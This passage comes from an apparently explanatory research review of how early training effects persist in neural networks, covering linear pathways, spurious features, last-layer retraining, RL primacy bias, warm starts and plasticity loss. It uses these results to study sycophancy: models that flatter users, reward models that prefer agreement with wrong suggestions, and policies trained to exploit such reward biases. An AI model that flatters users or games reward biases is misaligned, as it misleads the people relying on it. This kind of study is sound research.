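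Freezing pathway B late has almost no effect. If both pathways have already reached 4.9, only 0.2 remains to be learned, so the other pathway can end no higher than 5.1, compared with 4.9 for B.

Once an early solution explains the data, the error is close to zero. B can still learn, but every update to its weights is multiplied by that error, so further training on the same data barely changes them, even if a better solution exists.

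Kleinman and colleagues checked the equations by training a linear network with four layers per pathway on a small task with eight features. They froze pathway B for 150 epochs at different points in training. When they froze it at the start, pathway A learned all eight features. When they froze it at epoch 400, the pathways shared the four strongest features, which they had already learned, and A learned the other four. Freezing B at epoch 750 had a negligible effect.

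But the whole network computed the same answers in every case. The freeze only changed which pathway produced them, so this model explains a lasting difference inside a network but not a lasting loss of accuracy. The difference would matter if something later damaged pathway A.

### Data that the old solution cannot fit

In another experiment, the team froze B for the first 200 epochs and also made A permanently unable to carry the second-strongest feature. When B resumed learning, it learned only that feature. The result matches a 1972 experiment by the biologist Guillery, who covered one eye of young animals and damaged a small part of the retina in the other. The covered eye later took over vision only for the damaged region.

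The equations give the same result. If A can't carry the feature, the error is still about 10 when B starts learning again, and B grows to full strength after a delay. An early solution therefore blocks a later one only to the extent that the early one fits the later data.

Language models train on a different loss, but its gradient also shrinks as the model's predictions approach the training targets. As in Turner's account of early values, a model that flatters users would therefore be corrected mainly by examples in which the user is wrong.

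### Filling in a table

Kleinman and colleagues studied lasting harm to a network's answers using matrix completion, the problem of filling in the missing entries of a table. For example, a film service might have some of its viewers' ratings and want to predict the rest. The problem is solvable if the table has low rank, meaning that it is the sum of a few simple patterns. In each pattern, every row and every column has a number, and each entry is the product of its row's number and its column's number.

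The tables had 100 rows and 100 columns, and the network was usually trained on 2,000 of the 10,000 entries. The product of its D weight matrices was its estimate of the whole table. Training reduced the squared error on the training entries, and the error on the hidden entries showed whether the network had found the right patterns. A network with at least two layers tends to find a solution with few patterns if it starts from small weights. A pattern's strength follows the same law as a pathway's, so strong patterns grow quickly while weak ones stay near zero.

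The team trained networks on a table of rank 10, then switched to a different table of rank 5 for another 30,000 epochs. If the switch came within about 10,000 epochs, a three-layer network found a low-rank solution and predicted the hidden entries well. If it came later, after the network had learned many of the first table's patterns, the final solution contained too many patterns and predicted the hidden entries less well. The network could adjust the old patterns to fit the visible entries of the new table, but they gave wrong values elsewhere. Once the visible entries fit, they produced no error, so further training didn't remove the extra patterns.

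The harm depended on how the two tasks were related. Starting with a table of rank 2 or 5 did no damage, and neither did starting with a rank-10 table when 3,000 or more entries were visible. With 4,000 visible entries, the network ended up with exactly five patterns no matter how long it had trained on the first table. A rough count of free numbers may explain this. A 100-by-100 table of rank r has r(200 − r) of them, which is 975 for rank 5 and 1,900 for rank 10, so ten patterns can come close to fitting 2,000 entries of almost any table, but not 4,000.

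A single-layer network was unaffected, and a three-layer network was harmed more than a two-layer one. The deeper networks also had more room to get worse, because their error without any pretraining was only 0.053 for two layers and 0.0001 for three, compared with 0.795 for one. The single-layer error was high because every entry is a separate weight, so the network can't use the visible entries to predict the hidden ones.

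A long first phase of training made the final predictions worse even when the early data were correct. In one version, the networks first trained on 1,000 correct entries of the final table, and then on 1,250 or 1,500 entries that included the original ones. In this model, a developer who wants to undo the damage needs more varied data, because longer training on the same entries would not help.

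These results are compatible with the 2022 study of split images, in which Kleinman and colleagues reported that deep linear networks eventually discard a poor early solution. The networks discard it when the data allow only one answer, while the harm in matrix completion appears when the visible entries allow several.

### What the equations assume

The pathway equations are exact only for linear units, whitened inputs and special starting weights. Whitened inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, which isn't true of neighbouring pixels or words. This assumption also rules out a misleading cue that tends to appear with a genuine one. The starting weights must line up with the task's features so that each feature develops separately. The worked example also requires balance, which small random weights satisfy approximately. *Features are fate* (2024) uses deep linear networks to study transfer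 between tasks, and warns that these networks may miss effects that depend on nonlinearity.

Kleinman and colleagues repeated the freezing experiment with two kinds of nonlinear unit, ReLU and the S-shaped function tanh. Early, middle and late freezes had nearly the same effects as before, except that a freeze in the middle of training slightly shifted the features that a ReLU network had already partly learned. The basic pattern therefore doesn't depend on linearity, although the task had only eight possible inputs, and the team did not repeat the matrix experiments with nonlinear units.

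The equations also assume very small steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, showed that larger ones can undo the dominance of one pathway. Gradient descent cannot settle at a solution if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature of the loss there, because each step then overshoots by more than it corrects. For balanced pathways that fit the data, the curvature is

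D (a^(2−2/D) + b^(2−2/D))

With three layers and a target of 10, the curvature is about 65 if pathway A carries the whole feature and 51 if the pathways share it equally. A learning rate between 0.031 and 0.039 is therefore too large for the first solution but not for the second. Kim and Lee found that the resulting oscillations gradually move strength from the dominant pathway to the other, and they saw the same change in a small tanh network. With two layers, the curvature is 20 however the pathways divide the feature, so a large learning rate does not favour sharing.

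This may be partly why Pawlak's networks recovered from early damage when he reset the learning rate to a high value, but nobody has tested the connection.

### When error does not bring correction

In the two-pathway model, any remaining error eventually leads to learning, but this isn't true of every linear network. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, analysed reversal learning, in which a network has to learn the opposite of what it learned before. For example, a network might have two layers with one weight each, both equal to w, and have learned a strength of 10 when the new data require −10. Each weight then changes at the rate w(−10 − w²). Both shrink towards zero, more and more slowly, and never cross it, so the network stalls with an error of 10.

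If the two weights differ in size, the difference between their squares stays constant during training. They can't both reach zero, so one of them changes sign and the network learns the reversed task. In simulations, rounding errors eventually upset an exact balance and let the network escape, but only after a very long delay. Dominé and colleagues also showed that training on new tasks can overwrite earlier ones, so these models do not predict that early learning always lasts.

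*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) proves that nonlinear networks can also get stuck when units stop responding to any input or duplicate each other. An unresponsive unit gets no gradient, however large the error is. Duplicate units get identical updates, so ordinary gradient descent never separates them. In small networks, one step with random noise at 1 percent of the gradient's size began to separate the duplicates. Vision transformers also escaped the duplicated state after a small disturbance, but they did not move far from it.

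Near-duplicate units can be almost as hard to separate as exact duplicates. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a network of two ReLU units. The first task draws the units towards the same direction, and weight decay shrinks the angle δ between them exponentially. The second task requires the units to point in opposite directions. Only inputs that activate exactly one unit push them apart, and these make up a fraction δ/π of all inputs. All other inputs tend to draw the units slightly closer together.

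In one simulation, the first task lasted 400 units of training time, long enough for weight decay to shrink the angle by a factor of roughly 500 million. Idealised training on all possible inputs at once would recover after about 34 more units of time. Four runs with ordinary batches of 16 examples never drew an input that separated the network's units, and their loss stayed near 0.6, far above what the network could achieve. Zhao and colleagues proved that after long enough pretraining, this failure lasts for a time that grows exponentially as the learning rate shrinks. But if the length of pretraining is fixed, training with a small enough learning rate recovers.

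An early solution can therefore last even when it fits the new data badly, because correcting it requires errors on examples that indicate which weights to change, and these examples may be extremely rare. This loss of plasticity results from long training on a different task, with no faulty data involved.

### Features that fine-tuning inherits

Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) also studied which features from pretraining survive fine-tuning, in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*. They gave each input feature its own two weights, whose product is the feature's coefficient β. Pretraining leaves some coefficients non-zero, including some for features that are irrelevant to the new task.

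When several solutions fit the new data, fine-tuning favours the one with the lowest total penalty. In the limit that the paper studies, a feature absent from pretraining adds a penalty of |β|. An inherited feature adds no penalty if it keeps its sign and 2|β| if it reverses it, so an irrelevant inherited feature can stay without penalty. Enough noise-free data will still remove it, because no solution that includes it fits. Declèves and colleagues proved that, with noisy data, early stopping recovers all the relevant features without adding new irrelevant ones. But inherited irrelevant features may remain, and a larger noisy dataset does not generally guarantee their removal.

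Features with the wrong sign do get corrected, but this takes more evidence than adding a missing feature. In the equations, a feature enters the solution only when a running total of the gradient reaches a threshold. A missing feature starts 1 away from the threshold, and a wrongly signed one starts 2 away. By analogy, training on corrected ratings should be better at reversing a habit that the ratings directly contradict than at removing one that barely affects how well the model fits the ratings.

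The effect of pretraining on fine-tuning also depends on the size of the network's original random weights, as Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) derived for similar networks in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. They reset the output to zero before fine-tuning, so their theory describes the reuse of features, not the survival of wrong answers. Very large starting weights make fine-tuning almost independent of what pretraining taught. When the weights are small, a first layer that starts out larger than the second makes the network reuse its old features with little adaptation, while a relatively small first layer makes it more likely to pick out a few useful features, old or new. These two tendencies trade off, so no choice of starting weights maximizes both.

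Anguita and colleagues tested this by pretraining ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuning it on the other two. Networks whose earlier layers started with smaller weights did better on the new classes.

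## Misleading features that are learned first

Real data, unlike the inputs in the two-pathway model, often contain misleading cues that usually appear together with genuine ones. A misleading cue, called a spurious feature, predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. The intended cue is called the core feature. In Waterbirds, a standard test of this problem, a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The dataset's makers pasted photographed birds onto new backgrounds so that 95 percent of the training pictures, all but 240 of 4,795, show a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one.

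Average accuracy can hide a network's reliance on the background, so researchers also report its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network in the ordinary way. It correctly classified 98 percent of pictures mixed in the same proportions as the training data, but only 75 percent of those in the worst group.

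### Why simple cues come first

Gradient descent strengthens a feature faster if it is large, varies little and usually matches the label. A stretch of water has these advantages over the details of a bird. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, turned this preference for simple cues, known as simplicity bias, into a theorem about two-layer networks. They give each feature a noise ratio R, which is its random variation divided by its size. At a certain point early in training, the core feature's contribution to the output on a typical example is at most about

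√2 × R_spurious / R_core

If the spurious feature is ten times less noisy than the core feature, the core feature contributes at most 0.14 to an output that should be 1 or −1, so the output depends almost entirely on the spurious feature. The theorem assumes that very few examples break the pattern, and it does not describe the end of training. In an experiment with coloured handwritten digits, colour almost completely determined a small network's output for the first two epochs.

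A small advantage can be enough. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, analysed a network in which a feature's growth at each step is proportional to the square of what the network has already learned of it, so a small lead soon becomes a large one. The network learns the background first if

(strength of bird)³ < (strength of background)³ × (2α − 1)

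where α is the share of pictures that fit the pattern. With α at 0.95, the background only has to be about 4 percent stronger than the bird. But if the bird is clearly the stronger cue, the network learns it first, and this happened in a simulation even when 98 percent of examples fit the pattern. Networks have no special attraction to misleading cues, which come first only when they are easier to learn.

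### Gradient starvation

Learning one cue also slows the learning of others, because examples the network already gets right produce little gradient. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the network's response to the second at the end of training.

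The paper's simplest example has two classes of points on a plane. When a straight line could not separate the classes, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. After a slight shift made the classes just separable by a line, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimizer did not change this. Penalizing large outputs made the network use both positions again, because the penalty kept it from becoming very confident based on one feature.

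Starvation is most severe when the simple feature always predicts the label correctly. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), networks trained on data with several perfectly predictive features used only the simplest one. Scrambling the complex features did not affect their performance, while scrambling the simplest one reduced it to chance.

### After the network learns the core feature

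Spurious features in real data are usually wrong some of the time. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) controlled how often by using artificial examples made of lists of +1s and −1s. In a typical experiment, the core feature was the product of ten of these numbers and always equalled the label. The spurious feature was the product of only four others, which made it easier to learn, and it matched the label with probability λ. The network had 100 hidden units and trained on new examples throughout, so it could not memorise them.

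The network learned the spurious feature first. Making that feature simpler or more reliable delayed learning of the core feature, and even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one caused some delay. Reliability had little effect below a threshold, above which the delay grew sharply. Qiu and colleagues calculated that once the network makes the best use of the spurious feature, the gradient towards the core feature shrinks to 4λ(1 − λ) of its normal size, where λ is the fraction of examples on which the spurious feature is right. This is 96 percent when λ is 0.6, 19 percent when it is 0.95 and 4 percent when it is 0.99. It reaches zero only if the spurious feature is never wrong. Even when λ was 0.99, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

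The network's hidden units divided into two subnetworks. Units that had learned the spurious feature mostly kept responding to it, while others gradually learned the core feature. When λ was high, the spurious subnetwork kept its weights long after the network had fully learned the core feature, even with regularization. When λ was about 0.6, the spurious subnetwork weakened as the core feature developed.

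The loss function explains the difference. If c is the strength of the core subnetwork's answer and s that of the spurious one, the average loss is

loss = −λ log σ(c + s) − (1 − λ) log σ(c − s)

with σ as in the DPO formula. When λ is 0.95, the value of s that minimises the loss is 2.9 if the network knows nothing of the core feature, and it is still about 1.5 if c is very large. Every answer is correct as long as c is larger than s. But keeping some of the spurious feature makes the network more confident on the 95 percent of examples where the two agree, and this lowers the loss by more than the other 5 percent raise it. The best s is zero only when λ is 0.5, where the spurious feature carries no information.

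The spurious feature persists because it still helps the model fit the training data. Qiu and colleagues did not test whether it would persist after training on data that contradict it.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features below it. If the core and spurious features arrive there separately, a developer can change how much each one counts without changing the features themselves. Kirichenko and colleagues did this by freezing the trained network, discarding its last layer and training a new one on a small dataset in which all the groups were equally common. Accuracy on the worst group improved in image networks and in BERT:

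| Task | Spurious feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a group, such as Muslims | 55.6% | 70.1% |

In their own experiments, Qiu and colleagues traced the improvement to smaller last-layer weights on the spurious subnetwork. Retraining does not change the lower layers, so they keep everything they had learned about the background. A feature can therefore persist inside a network after the output has largely stopped relying on it. The retained feature might also make it easier for the network to relearn its reliance on the background, which would be a latent trace, but these experiments did not test that.

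The repair works only if the network has learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network on bird pictures with no exceptions to the pattern. Its accuracy on the worst group was 38 percent, but rose to 94 percent when they showed it the same kinds of birds on a plain grey background. However, the network had been pretrained on a large collection of photographs and may already have been able to recognise birds.

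Another test used no pretraining. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, a new last layer could not reliably tell cars from trucks. When the digit did not match the label in 1 percent of pictures, the new layer did almost as well as a network trained on the vehicles alone. Whether this repair is possible can therefore depend on a few exceptions in the original data.

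### Where the repair falls short

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the balance of both the original dataset and the one used for retraining. They found that retraining the last layer gave significant gains only when the second dataset was better balanced than the first, although earlier work had reported gains even when the second seemed just as unbalanced. When the second dataset was worse balanced, retraining did harm. The improvement comes from the new data rather than from retraining itself, so more training on the same flawed mixture should not be expected to fix the problem.

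Retraining the last layer on balanced data may not be enough to stop a model relying on a misleading feature if the same units respond to both that feature and the useful one. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, studied photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch on the skin beside them, and none of the cancerous ones did. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on cancerous lesions without a patch from 64 to 86 percent, but accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch fell from 94 to 78 percent. Some units that the new layer still used responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. No choice of last-layer weights can separate two features within a single unit. Le and colleagues illustrate these mixed responses with only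 a few pictures, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error such units cause.

Some learned biases also depend more on the lower layers. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, an ordinary image network based 21 percent of its classifications on shape rather than texture when the two conflicted. Retraining the last layer on pictures with misleading textures raised this to 34 percent, while training a whole network on such pictures gave 81 percent.

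The new last layer can have its own simplicity bias. Training usually favours small weights, and a feature that varies more needs a smaller weight to have the same effect. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the penalty on using a feature is inversely proportional to its variance. If the background feature has five times the standard deviation of the bird feature, its penalty is only a twenty-fifth as large. Rescaling the features to equal variance and removing the correlations between them improved accuracy on the worst-performing groups and did not require knowing which cue was spurious.

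### Changing the data instead

Deng and colleagues tested whether a good start protects a network from a spurious feature. They first trained on a balanced subset of Waterbirds, then added the remaining pictures ten at a time. Accuracy on the worst group was 90 percent, compared with 70 percent after ordinary training and 87 percent after training on the balanced subset alone. The network therefore kept relying on the birds after they added less balanced data.

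But this protection was easily lost. Deng and colleagues used momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to each step. When they reset this average after the balanced phase, the network soon learned the background and its accuracy on the worst group fell. In simulated data, this accuracy was 74 percent when they added all the remaining examples at once and 93 percent when they added them gradually. They selected the version of each network that did best on the worst group during training, so the results don't show how long the benefit of a good start would last.

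*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) selects better training data without knowing which pictures break the pattern. The method trains one network to rely too heavily on easy cues, then a second to learn what the first leaves unexplained. Each picture gets two difficulty scores, its average loss in each network over training. The method favours pictures whose easy cue is unhelpful and fills the remaining places using the second score.

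A new network trained on the selected tenth of Waterbirds reached 92 percent accuracy on the worst group, compared with 81 percent for training on the full dataset and 62 percent for training on a random tenth. Average accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent. The method prevents the problem by training a new network, so these results do not show that an existing network can recover. Fazla and Hashemi tested the method only on images.

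### Agreement as a spurious feature

Agreeing with the user is like the background in Waterbirds, and being helpful is like the bird. Even corrected ratings reward agreement whenever the user is right, so agreement can remain a useful cue.

The analogy is imperfect, because the labels in Waterbirds are correct, while the biased ratings that Shapira and colleagues analyse reward agreement directly.

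*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a more direct test that plants the phrase "Yes, you are right." in some of the training answers, for example 40 percent. A standard reward model was generally less accurate than versions with built-in protection against such cues, especially when the phrase was common. The test shows that reward models can pick up such a cue, but it doesn't show that they learn it before they learn what makes an answer good.

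Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried a repair similar to retraining the last layer on five finished reward models. They took the activations h that enter the final layer and found a direction p, of length one, that separates two kinds of answer, such as long and short. They then removed that direction before the model computed its score:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

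This reduced biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and an answer's position in a list. In the oldest model, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models dropped by less than one percentage point.

The repair did not work for agreement with users. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each model could answer correctly alone and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the wrong answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce this without drawbacks, such as making the models agree less with users who were right. As with the skin lesions, the useful and misleading signals overlap, so a simple change at the last layer can't separate them.

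Biases can also overlap. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Beigi and colleagues in which flattery and excessive length had nearly the same internal representation in a reward model. Training a language model to exploit either bias also increased the other.

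## Overfitting to early data in reinforcement learning and warm-started networks

In reinforcement learning, a learner called the agent observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward. The agent's own behaviour produces much of its training data, so an early mistake can affect what it sees later. Many agents store their experiences in a replay buffer and train repeatedly on random samples from it. The replay ratio is the number of weight updates for each new experience. A high ratio saves time when experiences are slow to collect, but the agent may overfit, fitting the few experiences it has so closely that it handles new ones badly.

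A replay buffer also gives early data extra influence, because the first experiences share the buffer with few others. In a run of T steps, the expected number of times the agent trains on an experience from step t is roughly proportional to ln(T/t). Over a million steps, the agent therefore trains on an experience from step 1,000 about ten times as often as one from step 500,000. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes primacy bias to this imbalance.

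### Good data that an agent cannot use

Nikishin and colleagues took early overfitting to an extreme to test how much harm it can do. They taught a simulated four-legged robot to run using Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard robot-control algorithm that normally makes one update per step. In the test condition, the agent collected 100 data points, made 100,000 updates on them, and only then began normal training. The agent still had not recovered after nearly a million new experiences. The team also tried eleven strengths of L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, and none helped.

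To test whether the damaged agent had moved too badly to collect useful data, the team trained an agent with nine updates per step, which performed poorly, and gave its buffer to a freshly initialised copy. The copy also made nine updates per step, but it improved rapidly and approached the best possible score. The data was therefore adequate, and the fault was in the first agent's network. The copy started with a full buffer and never had to train on only a handful of experiences, which fits the idea that the damage happened while the first agent had little data.

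### Resetting the network

If the data are good and the problem is in the network, it makes sense to replace the network and keep the data. Nikishin and colleagues periodically gave the last layers new random weights and kept the replay buffer. For SAC, whose networks have only about three layers, they reset all the layers.

Resets raised the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores. On Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games in which 0 is random play and 1 is human level, it rose from 0.380 to 0.478. On simulated control tasks with a maximum score of about 1,000, it rose from 501 to 656 for SAC and from 569 to 762 for DrQ, an algorithm that learns from pixels. These figures compare the best settings with resets to the best settings without them.

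At a fixed replay ratio, the effect varied enormously. These are SAC's scores with its other settings at their defaults:

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At SAC's normal ratio of one, scores were lower with resets, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the drop may be chance. Resets also didn't help much on some tasks, such as making a two-legged "cheetah" run. Primacy bias in these agents is therefore mostly a problem when they train very hard on little data.

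When the team emptied the buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. When they kept it, the new layers could relearn the task within a few thousand steps, because the buffer still held the record of what happened after each action. But since the new layers train on the same stored experiences as the old ones, a reset can remove overfitting but would not remove an error in the data, such as rewards for flattery.

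### Did the agents really overfit?

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the first experiment and came to a different explanation. SAC includes a network called the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow an action. It learns from a target that contains its own estimate:

target = reward + γ × estimated value of the next action

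The discount γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. If rewards are at most 1, true values are at most 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. But the agent may estimate a very high value for an action it has never tried. It has no data to correct this estimate, so the estimate raises the target for the preceding action, and the error can spread and grow.

The team collected 1,000 experiences on a simple task, spinning an object with a finger, and then made up to 100,000 updates on them. The critic's estimates grew absurdly large even for situations it had trained on, where an overfitted critic would have been accurate. Agents could still recover after more updates, but they did so more slowly, and some runs got stuck. When the team rescaled the critic's last features to a fixed length, the estimates stayed reasonable, and even after 100,000 updates the agent began learning immediately.

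This is strong evidence that runaway estimates caused much of the damage. It is weaker evidence against permanent harm, because this task was easier than making a four-legged robot run and the agents started with ten times as much data. Nikishin and colleagues had also seen inflated estimates that had not come down after hundreds of thousands of steps.

Hussing and colleagues also looked at ordinary training with 32 updates per step, where the estimates sometimes diverged late in a run. They suspect this happens because the agent has tried few of the possible situations and actions, rather than because of how early it is in training. If so, early data are harmful mainly because there are few of them.

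### Warm-started networks

Early training can harm a network even without rewards, a critic or any faulty data. A company that receives new pictures every day might save time by continuing to train yesterday's network, which is known as a warm start. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, imitated this by training networks on a random half of a dataset until they stopped improving, then on the whole dataset. They compared the results with networks that trained on the whole dataset from the start. Both fitted the training pictures about equally well, but the deep networks did worse on new pictures after a warm start:

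| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Three-layer network, plain gradient descent | 39.0% | 37.4% |
| Three-layer network, Adam | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Logistic regression, plain gradient descent | 40.5% | 39.6% |
| Logistic regression, Adam | 33.8% | 33.3% |

Logistic regression has a convex loss, so a warm start should do it little harm. Its small drops in accuracy here were close to the variation between runs. In deep networks, the size of the effect depended on the data. With Adam, warm-starting lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 6.4 percentage points on CIFAR-100 but only 0.1 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

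Training on half the data for just a few epochs did some damage, even though the warm-started networks trained for longer in total and eventually saw every picture. As in Pawlak's experiments with blurred images, the learning rate mattered. Some combinations of larger learning rates and smaller batches closed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting afresh. The final weights also had little in common with the warm start, so these networks seem to have recovered by losing most of what they had first learned.

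Ash and Adams found a remedy that takes less computation, "shrink and perturb". Before each new round of training, they multiplied every weight by a number λ below 1 and added a little random noise. In a network with L layers of ReLU units and no bias terms, shrinking the weights multiplies the final scores by λ^L. The same class still scores highest, but the network becomes less confident. Suppose a three-layer network scores the right class 10 points above its only rival, which gives that class a probability of 99.995 percent. With λ at 0.6, the lead falls to 2.16 points and the probability to 90 percent.

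Without shrinking, the network's predictions on the old pictures are so confident that the new pictures dominate training. Shrinking lets both halves contribute again. When pictures arrived 1,000 at a time, a λ of 0.6 gave the same accuracy as retraining from scratch each time, and training was much faster.

### Fitting new data and generalizing from it

A warm-started network can still fit any training data it is given, but it has lost some of its ability to generalize, or give correct answers for examples outside the training set. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) separated these two abilities in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*. They first trained four kinds of image network on as little as 10 percent of the data, with random labels on up to half of the pictures, and then on all the data with correct labels. Less data and more wrong labels in the first phase each lowered final accuracy on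 new pictures, even though the networks fitted the corrected training set almost perfectly.

Achille and colleagues' networks recovered from training on shuffled class names, but shuffled names still follow a consistent rule, whereas random labels force a network to memorise individual pictures.

Lee and colleagues then tried several existing methods for keeping networks able to learn. These made the networks fit the new data faster but did not improve accuracy on unseen pictures. Standard protections against overfitting, such as data augmentation, helped more, and shrink and perturb was the most effective overall. Even a combination of these methods only narrowed the gap.

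A method can improve warm-started networks without closing the gap between them and fresh ones. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout*, tested dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. It raised the accuracy of warm-started networks by 10.9 percentage points and that of fresh networks by 10.1 points, so nearly all of the original gap remained.

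### Dead units, large weights and collapsed features

Researchers now usually study these problems as plasticity loss. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, review the field and propose a general definition. In its simplest form, it compares two networks after equal training on the same new task:

plasticity loss = loss of the previously trained network − loss of a fresh network

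According to their survey, researchers have moved from early overfitting as an explanation to measurable changes inside the network. The 2026 survey for economists still lists primacy bias as a specific cause, alongside these changes.

One measure of a network's lost ability to learn is the number of dead units, which no longer respond to any input, and dormant units, which barely respond. A common test divides a unit's average activity by the average for its layer and counts the unit as dormant if the result is below a chosen threshold. As more units go dormant, the network has fewer left to learn with.

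Weights also tend to grow during training. Large weights make the loss more sharply curved, so a step size that used to work can overshoot. They can also push units into ranges where their output hardly changes with their input.

In feature-rank collapse, the activations entering the last layer vary along fewer and fewer directions. For example, a network might have 500 features that nearly always rise and fall together in ten groups, so it effectively has ten features. Situations that need different responses can then produce almost the same input to the last layer.

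These changes often occur together, but it is unclear which cause the others and which are symptoms. Lee and colleagues measured active units, weight size and feature rank in their warm-started networks, and none consistently tracked accuracy on new pictures. These changes may explain why some agents stop learning without explaining the harm from a warm start.

Plasticity loss also differs from the persistence of a particular error. A network with many dead units has trouble learning anything new, so its correct behaviors are as hard to change as its errors. Plasticity loss can also develop late in training. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports it even after long pretraining on a fixed mixture of text.

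Conversely, an early error can last in a network that learns other things well. Park and colleagues cite findings that deep linear networks do not lose plasticity, yet Kleinman and colleagues showed that early deficits can have lasting effects in these networks. A developer who fixes plasticity loss may therefore still have to correct the flattery, though this should be easier.

### When early behaviour determines later data

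Nikishin and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which an agent that performs poorly collects poor data, learns less from them and continues to perform poorly. Their experiments show the impaired learning more clearly than the poor data, since a fresh network did well on the failing agent's data. In one task with rare rewards, a DrQ agent reached the goal in about 2 percent of its attempts and still learned nothing from them.

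The data half could matter more for a flattering language model. Suppose the model gives a frank reply with probability q and agrees otherwise, and a single adjustable number θ sets the odds, so that q = σ(θ). The developer now rewards only frank replies and uses no anchor. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, θ rises on average at the rate

q(1 − q)

The factor q reflects how rarely a model that flatters produces the frank replies that training would reward. In SFT on frank replies written by someone else, θ rises at the rate 1 − q.

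With equal learning rates, a model that starts out frank 10 percent of the time takes about four times as long to reach 50 percent by reinforcement learning as by SFT. The ratio rises to 19 if the model starts at 1 percent, and to about 130 if it starts at 0.1 percent. The early habit eventually disappears, but a developer with a limited budget may stop training long before then. Small samples add to the difficulty, because if the model writes eight replies to each question and is frank 1 percent of the time, 92 percent of the questions produce no frank reply.

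The loop therefore depends on who writes the replies, and a developer can break it by supplying some good replies. Supervised training can have a similar loop if a model trains on labels it generated.

### Evidence from language models

Recent experiments show part of this loop in reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, where a program checks the model's answers. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that training on the model's own attempts disproportionately reinforces problems it could solve at the start, which interferes with other problems and leaves the model able to solve fewer of them.

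In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a model with 3 billion weights. They measured the share of test problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts. On one set, the share fell from 53.9 to 48.8 percent after training on problems of mixed difficulty, but only to 53.0 percent after training on hard problems alone. On a set of olympiad problems, training on hard problems raised the share from 68.8 to 69.9 percent, while training on easy ones lowered it to 66.4 percent.

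When the team trained the model for four times as long on the hard problems, it solved more and more problems that it couldn't solve before. But it also lost the ability to solve some easier ones and did worse overall. The model could clearly still learn, and later training could undo some of what it had learned first.

Nguyen and colleagues use "primacy bias" to mean the influence of pretraining on all later training, rather than the influence of the first examples within a stage. They tested this more directly with a small classifier of handwritten digits. They pretrained it on data in which some digits were much rarer than others, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the classifier took to learn the rare digits, though it did eventually learn them.

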